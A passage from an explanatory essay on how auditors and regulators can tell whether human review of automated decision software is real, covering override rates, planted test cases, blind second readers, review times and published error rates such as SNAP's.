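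If a tenth of reviewers make better decisions than the tool and the rest make worse ones, an agency might let only that tenth overrule it. Angelova and colleagues suggest something similar: training people to copy the best reviewers and restricting the worst. But they warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, even with about 610 cases per judge and several years of outcomes. Few employers or benefit offices have records that complete. Green would require the agency to publish evidence that its staff can oversee the tool, and to win public approval, before using it at all.

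## How can an outsider tell whether review is real?

A rejected applicant usually has only an email to examine. A regulator, an auditor or a court can obtain more, most importantly the log of what the software recommended and what the reviewer then did. The override rate is the easiest figure to calculate from that log because it doesn't require rereading any files. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes early ICO advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation, and a log with no overrides looks a lot like routine approval.

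### What an override rate can show

For adverse recommendations, the expected rate is

override rate = r × [e × d + (1 − e) × f]

The first product inside the brackets represents the errors that reviewers correct, and the second represents the correct recommendations that they overturn. Suppose they properly review every case (r = 100%) and 10% of the recommendations are wrong. If they correct 60% of the errors and overturn 2% of the correct recommendations, the rate is 6% + 1.8% = 7.8%.

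Real rates can be far lower, like the 0.58% in Poland. A rate below 1% could mean that the system is rarely wrong, that reviewers miss most of its mistakes, or that they read only a few of the files. Each organisation in this table handles 10,000 adverse recommendations (the figures are invented).

| Organisation | Override rate | Errors corrected | Errors that stand | Correct recommendations overturned |
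|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong 1% of the time, careful reviewers | 0.9% | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Tool wrong 10% of the time, 11.5% of files properly reviewed | 0.9% | 69 | 931 | 21 |
| Same tool, every file read, 5% of errors caught | 0.9% | 50 | 950 | 40 |
| Same tool, careful reviewers | 7.8% | 600 | 400 | 180 |
| Tool wrong 2% of the time, overconfident reviewers | 7.8% | 40 | 160 | 740 |

An auditor who knows only the override rate can't distinguish between the first three rows, although the second and third leave more than 20 times as many errors uncorrected as the first. A high override rate is no more reliable, since 95% of the changes in the last row are mistakes. The same ambiguity affects an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS reports that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, which may reflect well-founded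 trust or very little independent judgment.

The override rate also depends on how willing reviewers are to disagree. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to spot errors from the readiness to act on a doubt. A standard measure of the ability is z(d) − z(f), where d is the share of errors caught, f is the share of correct recommendations overturned, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. This measure is about 2.3 for reviewers who catch 60% of errors and overturn 2% of correct recommendations, for bolder reviewers with rates of 85% and 10%, and for timid ones with 20% and just under 0.1%. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, these equally able reviewers will override roughly 8%, 18% and 2% of its recommendations.

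In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on software security, Ghanem (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. How soon an auditor can conclude this depends on the error rate. A reviewer expected to override 7.8% of cases has about one chance in 3,400 of approving 100 in a row, so such a run would be strong evidence that the review is not real. If the expected rate is 0.9%, the chance is 40%, and the same run would be very weak evidence.

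A manager who knows that outsiders watch the override rate can set a quota for overrides. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time and staff overturn 5% of its recommendations at random, without opening a file, the log will contain 500 overrides for every 10,000 recommendations. About 450 of those overrides will reverse a correct recommendation.

### Planting errors with known answers

A more direct way to measure d is to put known errors into the queue. An auditor takes, say, 50 old refusals later overturned on appeal, changes the names and dates, attaches the original wrong recommendations, and mixes the files in with live cases. The catch rate is the share of these refusals that reviewers overturn. The auditor also has to plant some correct refusals, because otherwise a reviewer who overturned everything would get a perfect score. Each planted case must be removed before it triggers a letter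 or a payment.

The EDPS describes how airport security tests screeners with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether they caught or missed each one. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, includes regular tests of this kind, with the accuracy and speed of each response recorded. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, but only as an option.

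Reviewing 50 planted cases at ten minutes each takes just over eight hours of reviewers' time, and disguising the cases takes longer. If reviewers catch 30 of them, the estimated detection rate, d, is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. Halving that margin requires 200 planted cases.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. An old refusal that lost on appeal is, after all, an error that somebody noticed. Ghanem's paper includes a ratio that measures the problem:

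ρ = share of the system's own errors that reviewers miss ÷ share of planted errors that they miss

If reviewers miss 20% of the planted errors but 50% of the real ones, ρ is 2.5, and the test suggests a catch rate of 80% when the true rate is 50%. Staff can widen this gap by warning each other about planted files, and managers can widen it by choosing easy files or announcing the test week. Ghanem recommends keeping the test cases confidential and changing them regularly. In hiring, where few answers are certain, the auditor may have to plant only factual mistakes, such as a qualification that the tool overlooked.

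### Deciding again without the first answer

To find out how many real errors reviewers miss, someone has to decide real cases again. The auditor draws a random sample of adverse recommendations, including those that the first reviewer overturned, and gives a second reader each full file without the score or the first decision. Comparing the second reader's decisions with the recommendations estimates e. Comparing them with the first reviewer's decisions shows how many errors that reviewer corrected and how many they added. This measures r × d but not r and d separately, so a team that reads half the files and catches 80% of the errors in them gets the same result as one that reads every file and catches 40%.

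Second readers make mistakes too. Suppose 40 of 1,000 final decisions are wrong. A second reader who catches 60% of those errors, but wrongly objects to 5% of the correct decisions, will disagree with the first reviewer 72 times and be right in only 24 of those cases. A third person or a panel therefore has to settle the disputed cases.

Agreement isn't proof either, because an auditor who used the deployer's own model as the second reader could easily mistake a shared error for confirmation. In *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), eight configurations of the language model GPT-4o sorted 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. On 191 of them, all eight agreed with one another but not with the human coders, though the human coders may have been wrong about some of these.

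The sample size depends on what the auditor wants to establish. If a share q of decisions is wrong, the chance that k randomly chosen files are all correct is (1 − q)^k. Setting this to 5% gives k ≈ 3/q. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies this rule to checking AI-drafted work. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong, an auditor needs to check about 300 files and find no errors, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes per file. Exposing bad review takes far fewer files. If one decision in ten is wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong decision, although the second reader still has to recognise it.

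The EDPS checklist gives sampling 10% of decision logs as an example and says the sample should include different outcomes. A percentage is an odd way to set a sample size. The deployer with 3,000 adverse recommendations a day and five reviewers would need seven more people to reread 10% properly. An employer with 200 rejections would reread 20 files and learn little.

Managers can influence the result by choosing the files, tidying them beforehand or leaving out awkward ones. In Yorke's experiment, counting only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed raised the main configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any answers. An organisation that dropped the cases its second readers found hard could make its reviewers look more accurate in the same way.

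Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* reports that ad hoc spot checks are not enough to count as review under the ICO's draft guidance, because they leave some decisions entirely unchecked.

### A judgment before the score

An organisation can learn how recommendations affect its reviewers by having them record their own judgment first, then see the recommendation and make a final decision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers' initial judgments differ from 70 of the wrong ones, but after seeing the recommendations, they reject only 40 of those 70. An ordinary log would show the 40 corrections but not the 30 cases where reviewers first disagreed with the recommendation and then accepted it.

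*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the system's output, and that they give a written reason whether they agree or disagree with it. Ghanem proposes reporting the share of decisions that have this earlier judgment on record, and how often it differs from the system's. The paper treats the benefit of recording a judgment first as a hypothesis, because the support so far is indirect.

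Reading every file unaided uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save, so a large deployer might do it for a random 5% of cases. Staff in a hurry can defeat the test by typing "refuse" every time. Hiding the score also doesn't work if the queue contains only adverse recommendations, because staff then know what the system recommended. The organisation has to mix in some favourable ones.

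### Time, score bands and groups

Time per case is easy to collect and can show that review did not happen. Nobody reads a medical file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each denial. It is weaker evidence that review did happen, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. If someone spends ten seconds on each of 95 files and leaves five others open for an hour each, the average is over three minutes, but the median is ten seconds. An auditor should ask for the median and compare it with how long a competent person needs.

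Shorter reviews can be legitimate when a tool improves. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who weighs the cost of checking against the cost of missed errors checks for

V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†)

minutes. Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, q is the share of outputs that are wrong, and q† is the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. With Lijo's example values of five minutes for κ and 0.85% for q†, the reviewer spends about 12 minutes on each case when 10% are wrong, but less than one minute when 1% are. Those values assume that an uncaught error costs ten hours of work. If it costs someone their home, careful checking remains worthwhile at much lower error rates.

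Reviewers may also check less when they believe the tool rarely makes mistakes. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, not people. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. An auditor who finds very short review times might therefore ask what managers have told staff about the tool's accuracy.

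Override rates by score band take just as little effort to collect, and they would reveal the problem with the ICO's red candidates. Suppose reviewers overturn 78 of 300 rejections just below the threshold and none of the 700 further down. The overall rate is 7.8%, the same as for the careful reviewers in the table, but most of the rejected applicants may have had no review. The auditor should set the bands in advance so that a manager can't merge a neglected band with the one next to it.

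Override rates by group are harder to interpret, because unequal rates can be a good sign. If 15% of the adverse recommendations about one group are wrong and 5% of those about another, reviewers who treat both alike (d = 60%, f = 2%) will override 10.7% and 4.9% respectively. Equal override rates here would suggest that reviewers were missing more of the errors about the first group, or overturning too many correct recommendations about the second. The auditor therefore needs a separate error rate for each group from the blind sample, but many organisations lack the personal data to calculate one.

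### People who never appealed

Reversal rates on appeal cover only the cases people appealed. An auditor can check the rest by reviewing a random sample of uncontested refusals as if each person had appealed, much as Michigan re-examined its unappealed fraud penalties. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 people appeal and 800 win. If the auditor reverses 12 of 200 uncontested refusals, there are probably around 540 wrong refusals among the 9,000 that nobody appealed, though with a sample that small the true figure could easily be 300 or 800.

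The agency has a reason not to re-examine its refusals, because each case costs as much as an appeal and the agency then owes money to the people it wrongly refused. It can also keep the number of wrong refusals it finds low by having the examiner read only the existing papers. This leaves out the missing documents that people often supply when they appeal.

American food aid comes closest to a published version of this test. The US Department of Agriculture's Food and Nutrition Service publishes a Case and Procedural Error Rate for households whose benefits a state denied, terminated or suspended. The national rate was 44.5% in the 2023 fiscal year, up from 23% in 2016. In 2024 it was 18.4% in Idaho and 82.3% in Georgia, according to the service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* table. States can also publish their own results, as the New Mexico Health Care Authority does in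 its monthly *SNAP Performance Report*.

In these figures, a case counts as an error if the state made the wrong decision, broke a procedure, sent an unclear notice or acted late. The figures therefore do not mean that Georgia wrongly refused four households in five. The rate also covers all decisions, whether or not software played a part. A claimant who wants to know how often the state wrongly refuses people would learn far more from the rate of wrong decisions alone than from the total.

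### What organisations would have to report

Organisations that use decision software have no common measure of the quality of human review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) called for standardised metrics in 2025, and its checklist names several, including the error detection rate, override frequency and average reaction time. But the checklist doesn't define them in detail or set a minimum score. It is a self-assessment for EU institutions, and the EDPS says it is not a formal test of compliance. An institution could truthfully tick the box for measuring error detection even if its reviewers caught only one error in 20.

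Yorke found a similar gap in 37 UK and EU policy documents, which mostly leave the choice of measures and thresholds to organisations. The experiment with parliamentary questions shows why this matters for override rates. Yorke applied one rule to all eight configurations, referring an output to a person if its confidence score was below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9% of outputs in one configuration and 41.0% in another. Suppose reviewers correct 60 outputs out of 10,000 in each case. The override rate is 67% in the first and 1.5% in the second, purely because of how many cases reach a reviewer. (The score did not always reflect the model's confidence in its final answer, and no people reviewed the flagged outputs, so this illustrates the problem rather than measuring it.)

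Before anyone could compare two organisations that make the same kind of decision, both would have to report at least:

- the number of adverse recommendations, the rule that determines which of them reach a reviewer, and the override rate in each score band;
- the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and the share of planted correct recommendations that they overturn, using a common set of cases that an outside body keeps and changes;
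- the share of final adverse decisions that a blind second reader finds wrong, including decisions that nobody appealed, with the sample size and any exclusions.

Deployers could produce the first set from logs that many already keep. The other two need an independent body to run the tests and agreement within each sector on what counts as an error. Median review times would help explain a poor result, but they are a weak basis for comparing organisations when one's files run to two pages and another's to 50.

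A court deciding one person's case needs a record of what the reviewer opened, when they opened it, and what they wrote before submitting their decision. A good average across cases doesn't show that anyone looked at that person's file. Burges Salmon notes that the ICO's draft guidance emphasises keeping records of how and when human involvement took place.
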